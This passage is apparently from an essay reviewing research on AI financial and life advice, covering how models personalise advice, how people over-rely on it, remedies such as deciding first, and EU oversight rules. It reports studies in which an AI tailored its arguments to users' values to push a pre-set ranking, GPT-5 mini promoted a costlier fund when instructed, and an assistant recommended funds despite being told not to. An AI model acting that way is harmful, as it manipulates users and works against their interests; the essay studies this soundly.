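Some recent tests support this. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) presented 1,000 invented clients to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in equities. Their choices depended mainly, as they should, on how much risk the client was willing to take and how long she could leave the money invested.

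This result isn't comparable with the one for the Canadian advisers, whose clients' traits explained only 13% of the variation. The models were given a tidy list of everything relevant, and the test left out most of what complicates real portfolios, such as old investments and clients with ideas of their own. Human advisers might also have looked attentive in such a test. In Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study, where professionals and models were given the same clients, most of the models were less responsive than the professionals.

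Real clients' questions are also untidy. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write the questions they would put to a chatbot about spending and investing. The researchers then simulated whole lifetimes. For each year, they took a question from a participant close in age and income to the simulated person, inserted the simulated person's finances, and had GPT-5.2 answer it. The simulated person followed the advice and began the next year with the savings that remained.

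They compared the results with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives. On the whole, following the advice would have brought people's behaviour closer to the theory. Nearly everyone over 30 would have had substantial savings, and more than 99% of people would have owned equities, mostly through broad funds.

The advice adapted poorly when people's circumstances changed. People who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings, and retired people spent too little of their savings. The advice improved when the researchers replaced people's own questions with one that supplied full financial details and asked for professional planning. Much of the personalisation therefore depended on people knowing what to tell the chatbot.

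A good human adviser asks for missing information, and language models can do this too, at least in part. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 people in which the models often matched human advisers at finding out what people wanted, but had trouble when a person's wishes conflicted. If a model misunderstood someone's preferences, it could steer them towards unsuitable investments. Participants were poor judges of the advice they received, and were more satisfied with an extroverted chatbot even though its advice was worse.

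Advice can also depend on the wrong things, such as the asker's gender. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, advice on questions written by men led to about 5% more wealth at retirement than advice on questions written by women. To find out why, the researchers added a random label, such as "I am a man", to questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gender gap in recommended equity shares came from differences in the questions men and women asked. The other third came from the model giving different advice on the same question depending on the label. Research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite found that human advisers also treat men and women differently.

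Pictures or associations that have no bearing on an investment can sway a model too. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found that such cues changed models' recommendations even though their probability estimates stayed close to correct, so a client who checked only the forecast would not have noticed the problem.

AI advice could well be more personal than the standard list at a German bank, and for many people it would improve on what they do now. There is much weaker evidence that it beats an attentive professional, because most studies compare models with a theory or with people who received no advice.

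### Many advisers or a few models

With thousands of human advisers, the advice a client gets depends heavily on luck. Suppose that 60% in equities is right for each of 1,000 clients, but half of them have an adviser who recommends 50% and half have one who recommends 70%. The average recommendation is right, but each client's is 10 points off. If they all ask a chatbot that recommends 55% instead, each client's recommendation is only 5 points off, but the average is now 5 points too low.

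Each client is better off with the chatbot, but it poses a danger to the market as a whole. If an update changed the chatbot's recommendation from 55% to 45%, all 1,000 clients might sell at about the same time and push prices down. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) warns of this kind of herding if a few providers supply most AI tools.

Individual shares may be more exposed to this than broad funds. According to a summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty assets and put 18–20% of the money into the chip maker Nvidia. The companies the models chose had appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as an average firm. Choukhmane and colleagues found only small amounts in individual shares, so the danger may depend on whether people ask for help with their savings or for shares to buy.

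Human advisers aren't as independent as the example assumes. The Canadian advisers differed in how much risk they liked, but most shared a faith in active funds. Shared errors like that don't cancel out, however many advisers there are. Advice from the major AI models also varies somewhat. The three in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* differed significantly in how much risk they recommended overall, so a client's equity share could depend on which app she opened, much as a Canadian client's depended on her adviser.

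However, a model's leanings are easier to find and correct than a human adviser's. Researchers can test a model on 1,000 invented clients in a day and publish the results, and the developer can then change its advice to everyone at once. Researchers would need years of records to learn as much about one human adviser, and correcting that adviser would not help other advisers' clients.

### Loyalty, questions and price

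Some human advisers, though fewer than people may assume, have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests ahead of their own. The Canadian advisers had a weaker obligation to deal "fairly, honestly and in good faith" and to recommend suitable investments. Since 2010, German law has required advisers to record what they recommend and why, and to give the client a signed copy. A client who loses money can use that record to complain.

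A duty of loyalty for AI would have to apply to the company behind the chatbot, since the model earns no commission. It could forbid a bank from instructing its chatbot to promote an expensive fund. It would do less to prevent honest mistakes, because an adviser who sincerely believes in active funds, and buys them for himself, is being loyal when he recommends them to a client.

It is sensible for clients to ask a human adviser how he invests his own money, but the same difficulty makes the question less useful. The answer would expose an adviser who sells funds he wouldn't buy himself. But many of the Canadian advisers could truthfully have said that they owned the same expensive funds, which would have wrongly reassured their clients. A chatbot has no investments to ask about, and the reasons it gives for a recommendation may not be the ones that determined it.

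InvestmentNews' *Advisors risk damaging trust when clients turn to AI for validation* (2026) describes research suggesting that human advisers may react badly when clients ask a chatbot about the advisers' recommendations, and may put less effort into the relationship.

Human advisers can also get to know their clients over time, but this advantage is often small. The typical client in Foerster and colleagues' data had been with the same adviser for three years, and the average client of the German bank saw an adviser no more than once a year. Someone who talks to a chatbot every week may tell it more about her finances than she ever tells her adviser, though this helps only if the chatbot stores what she says.

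Cost keeps many people from using a human adviser at all. A 2.7% fee on the median Canadian account, which held about $27,000, comes to roughly $740 a year. Baeckström and Matkovskyy cite surveys in which only 10% of UK adults and 27% of US adults used a financial adviser, with cost among the reasons. Without a chatbot, most of the others would decide alone or ask a relative rather than hire a professional. The relative may be loyal and know them well, but may also keep all his own savings in cash.

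## What helps people keep a decision their own?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the way a system influences the decision. Better figures would help a doctor who misjudges her patient's risk, but not one who judges it correctly and orders a scan because she fears a lawsuit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Both mainly guard against mistaken beliefs. The paper notes that people may also over-rely on a system to avoid responsibility for the outcome, and a better explanation wouldn't remove that motive.

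### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they consult the chatbot. Ruth could write down that she gives her relationship a 40% chance, would need 50% to go, and is leaning towards staying. Designers call this kind of step a "cognitive forcing function" because it makes people think when they might otherwise accept the chatbot's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

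However, people still defer to advice after making their own decision first. In experiments on the weight of advice, participants give an estimate before they see the advice, and they still move 39% of the way towards it on average. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants moved 51% of the way from their independent assessment to the AI's. They moved towards it whether or not this improved their answer, and the AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure.

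People can also record how sure they are of their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. If someone with a confidence of 2 had a 60% chance of switching (odds of 1.5), someone with a confidence of 3 would have about a 47% chance (odds of 0.87). This doesn't show that stating their confidence made people more careful, because confident people might have kept their answers anyway.

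A written record may be more useful after the decision. Many people in the trolley experiments mistook the chatbot's view for their own, and a note written beforehand would have exposed the mistake. If Ruth wrote "leaning towards staying" and now intends to go, she can at least ask herself what changed her mind.

### Asking what matters first

A system could protect a user's priorities, and their view of how bad each possible mistake would be, by asking about them before any discussion begins, as value-flexible medical software might. But the wording of the question can affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran say that asking for people's preferences is itself an intervention. They cite experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when the description gave survival rates instead of death rates. Other research found that people's preferences differed depending on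 whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If a chatbot asks Ruth only how much she would regret passing up the job, it has already drawn her attention to one of the two possible mistakes.

It would be fairer to ask about both mistakes in the same terms and then show her what her answer implies. If she says that losing the relationship would be twice as bad as needlessly giving up the job, she should take the job only if she thinks the relationship has more than a two-in-three chance of lasting. If that threshold seems far too high, she can change the ratio before she hears any advice.

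Kanwal and Tran also distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and general values. On the evening after a quarrel, Ruth may want above all to get away, and a system that asks only what she wants will record that. A simple check would be to ask her again a few days later. The case for these questions still rests more on argument than on trials that compare decisions made with and without them.

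*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends adding friction at critical decision points. For example, if someone with a job offer asks a system to draft an acceptance letter, the system could first ask whether they have decided to take the job.

### Showing consequences in place of a recommendation

A system can show a doctor the probability of cancer and the likely results of scanning and of waiting without recommending either. This addresses her fear of being blamed for going against a recommendation more directly than asking her to think harder does. It works less well if she treats a high number as advice, so hiding some numbers can help.

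Several researchers have tested tools that supply information and leave the choice to the user. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of pilots in which one version of a tool recommended an airport and another pointed out constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted the second version more readily and over-relied on it less. They decided fastest when the tool did both, so a recommendation may still be useful when time is short.

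Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Ruth can check a chatbot's claim that her contract allows remote work on Fridays in a minute if it quotes the clause. She has little to check against when it explains why her relationship has a 60% chance of lasting.

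### Feedback on the user's own reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues built two assistants for a simulated investment platform, both using GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell when users pressed a button. ExtendAI first asked users to write down their plan and their reasons, then returned the text with its comments inserted in bold. The researchers told ExtendAI to point out gaps and risks without recommending particular funds, but in early tests it occasionally recommended them anyway.

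The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio from 31 funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. They chose their first funds without help, then revised the portfolio once with each assistant, in random order.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average increase in the number of countries in the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
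| Felt confident in the decision | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing how the portfolio performed | 67% | 43% |
| Would use such an assistant in real life | 76% | 86% |

People seem to have kept more of their own plan with ExtendAI than with RecommendAI. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the plan people had written, while with RecommendAI, 45% of trades came from the assistant's suggestions. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people may already have been considering a fund that RecommendAI suggested. Portfolios made with ExtendAI were spread at least as well across countries as those made with RecommendAI, but slightly less well across industries.

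Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people understood their risks better with ExtendAI, because their confidence beforehand matched their satisfaction afterwards. But the study was small, and the researchers reported no statistical tests. The increase in the number of countries varied so much between participants that a difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. ExtendAI users spent about eight minutes writing out their reasons, and nobody tested whether doing this without feedback would have helped as much.

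A drawback of this method is that people who had thought their plan through tended to defend it. One admitted to dismissing useful comments as noise, and others looked for sentences that confirmed their strategy. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws lessons from the same comparison, notes that advice can come too late, once people have settled on what to do. A chatbot that builds on Ruth's reasoning could avoid steering her towards its own priorities and still strengthen a bad idea of hers, particularly if it is sycophantic.

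Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Some felt that RecommendAI had left them out of the decision, while others found ExtendAI's comments too general to act on. A designer who offered only ExtendAI's kind of help would override the wishes of people who want a recommendation, so it may be better to let users choose.

### Asking several AIs

People can also seek a second opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether advice from several AIs improves decisions or pressures people into agreeing. In its first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. For each one, they recorded an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Each AI was a simple prediction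 model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put the reasons for the model's predictions into words.

People's first answers were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no clear difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

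The table shows how people who had three advisers responded when their own answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Accepted a correct majority: all three agreed | Accepted a correct majority: one dissented | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
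| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter on the panel made people much more likely to keep a right answer when the majority was wrong, but also much more likely to reject a majority that was right. Overall, people who had disagreed with the panel ended up slightly more accurate when the panel was unanimous, though the difference was clear only on income.

Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If the AIs' mistakes were independent, the odds that a majority is right would be

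odds = (0.7 / 0.3)^m

where m is how many more AIs support the majority answer than oppose it. Three AIs that agree give odds of about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. A two-to-one split gives only 70%, the same as one AI alone. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the high rate of agreement with unanimous panels as over-reliance, but much of it could be a reasonable response to stronger evidence.

The real probability after a unanimous answer is probably lower than 93%, because all the models learned from the same 500 cases and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. This matters more for someone who puts the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learned from much the same text, so three recommendations to move may all reflect the same leaning. Ruth might do better to ask one of them for the best case against its own advice, though she should then remember that it argued the other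 side because she asked it to.

Some participants reported social pressure, and one said that repeated similar opinions felt pressuring. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs a more human-like style. People found these panels more useful on some tasks but didn't conform to them more on average. A three-to-two split among five AIs didn't improve accuracy on any task, perhaps because it confused people or because the AIs disagreed on the hardest cases.

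### When the system knows the user

A chatbot with information about Ruth's values might use it to give her suitable advice or to sell her something. The second use has become more practical as companies give chatbots more personal information. In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a feature that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested how such information affects a choice with no single right answer. They asked 240 people to rank three drug company shares that were about equally good investments. Participants then discussed the ranking with an AI and ranked the shares again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings, regardless of what the participant preferred.

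For half of the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, but kept the same recommendation and evidence. The share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking about doubled. Adapting the AI's manner of speaking to a participant's personality instead had no reliable effect on the ranking.

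People whose values the AI had used didn't rate it as more trustworthy, likeable or correct, so a company that monitored only users' ratings would have missed the influence. Participants noticed the personalisation and reported feeling more influenced, which suggests that telling people about it wouldn't be enough to protect them. Warnings similarly failed with biased writing assistants.

The AI adapted its reasons but not its recommendation, so this isn't the value-flexible advice McDougall wanted. A regulator could test a system for this problem with two invented users who have the same finances but opposite attitudes to risk. If both got the same recommendation with different arguments, the system would be using their values to persuade them.

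Personalisation had much weaker effects when the AI was not told what to recommend. For *Tailored to you* (September 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A second group's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality, and a third group's had no personal information.

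People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on and rated it as more useful and competent. Personalisation didn't clearly increase any of this. In a test of over-reliance at the end, it also didn't make people more willing to accept impossible suggestions. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, but the researchers didn't correct this result for the number of comparisons they made.

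After the first conversation, people with personalised chatbots reported being less receptive to their chatbot's advice than the control group did. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But on the first day the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on, only instructions to personalise its replies, so those instructions may explain the difference better than any stored information about the user. Receptiveness rose in every group over the following days, and fastest in the questionnaire group.

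Disclosure of personal information also rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. These disclosures give the chatbot more material for good advice. They also make it harder to replace, because a user who has told it about her family for a year would have to start again with another chatbot, or with a friend who knows none of it.

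The study also measured how comfortable people were seeking advice from other people. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts than before. The questionnaire group's comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. The difference between the questionnaire and control groups was statistically significant for experts and just missed significance for friends. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't establish that the conversations caused the decline. But it gives some reason to doubt that personalisation itself draws people away from human advisers, since the questionnaire group's chatbot started with the most information and that group showed no such decline for friends or experts.

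Five days is a short time, and nobody measured whether participants' decisions came to fit their values better or worse. For now, the purpose for which a system uses information about someone's values seems to matter more than whether it has that information.

### What developers promise

Developers have written some of these protections into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to protect users' ability to reason for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on it. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't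 be comfortable disclosing. These rules resemble the endorsement and awareness tests for displacement and share their weaknesses.

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering can include selective emphasis and leaving out relevant viewpoints. The Model Spec also instructs models not to be sycophantic.

Some experiments bear on whether models meet these standards, although the researchers didn't design them to test either document. For instance, the chatbots that acted as neutral thinking partners still shifted people's priorities, but nobody measured whether they did so through the selective emphasis that the Model Spec warns against.

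In the experiment on fund fees, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted the more expensive provider when instructed to. The agenda came from whoever wrote the instructions, so a rule about the model's own agenda doesn't clearly cover it. Anthropic lets operators restrict and customise Claude but not make it work against users' basic interests. It is debatable whether recommending a slightly worse fund does that, and users who can't see the instructions lack the information to argue that it does.

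### The European duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring and lending as high-risk. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, particularly one that gives recommendations. A general chatbot that advises someone about a job offer would usually fall outside these rules.

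The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

The European Commission's research centre tested human oversight of AI and found that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment in detail.

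The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay. The researchers used these results to train AI systems that predicted how well an applicant would work or how much they would repay. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

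In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 were randomly assigned to decide alone, 474 to see grades from the fair AI, and 477 to see grades from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done at work or repaid a loan.

Most people followed the AI only loosely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But its advice still affected their choices. People who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI didn't remove nationality bias.

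Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This description fits individual decisions better than the overall result. A reviewer looking at one case would usually have seen a professional using her own judgement, but a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices turned a preference for women into one for men.

This happened even though the researchers had told people who used the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They had also asked all the professionals beforehand which characteristics mattered to them, and showed those with an AI its priorities in the same format as their own. This is close to the remedy of asking people first what matters to them. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with and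 without an AI, so the advice didn't replace them. But some of those preferences were themselves discriminatory, so a lender's decision could be their own and still be unfair to the borrower.

The experiment may understate what oversight can do. The professionals were paid for choosing applicants who performed well, not for treating them equally, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely. In a real bank, discrimination could break the law and lead to a fine. However, the professionals the researchers interviewed said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

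The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on the results. EU Policy Lab recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of the decisions that people and AI reach together. A bank with records of 10,000 decisions can detect a bias towards men that a loan officer couldn't detect in her own choices between 12 pairs of applicants. EDPS (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that common assumptions about human oversight are often too optimistic.

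*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the Centre's study, also proposes ways for overseers to justify their overrides. A good reason could help the bank improve the system. But requiring reasons only for overrides would discourage overriding, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The bank could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the recommendation.
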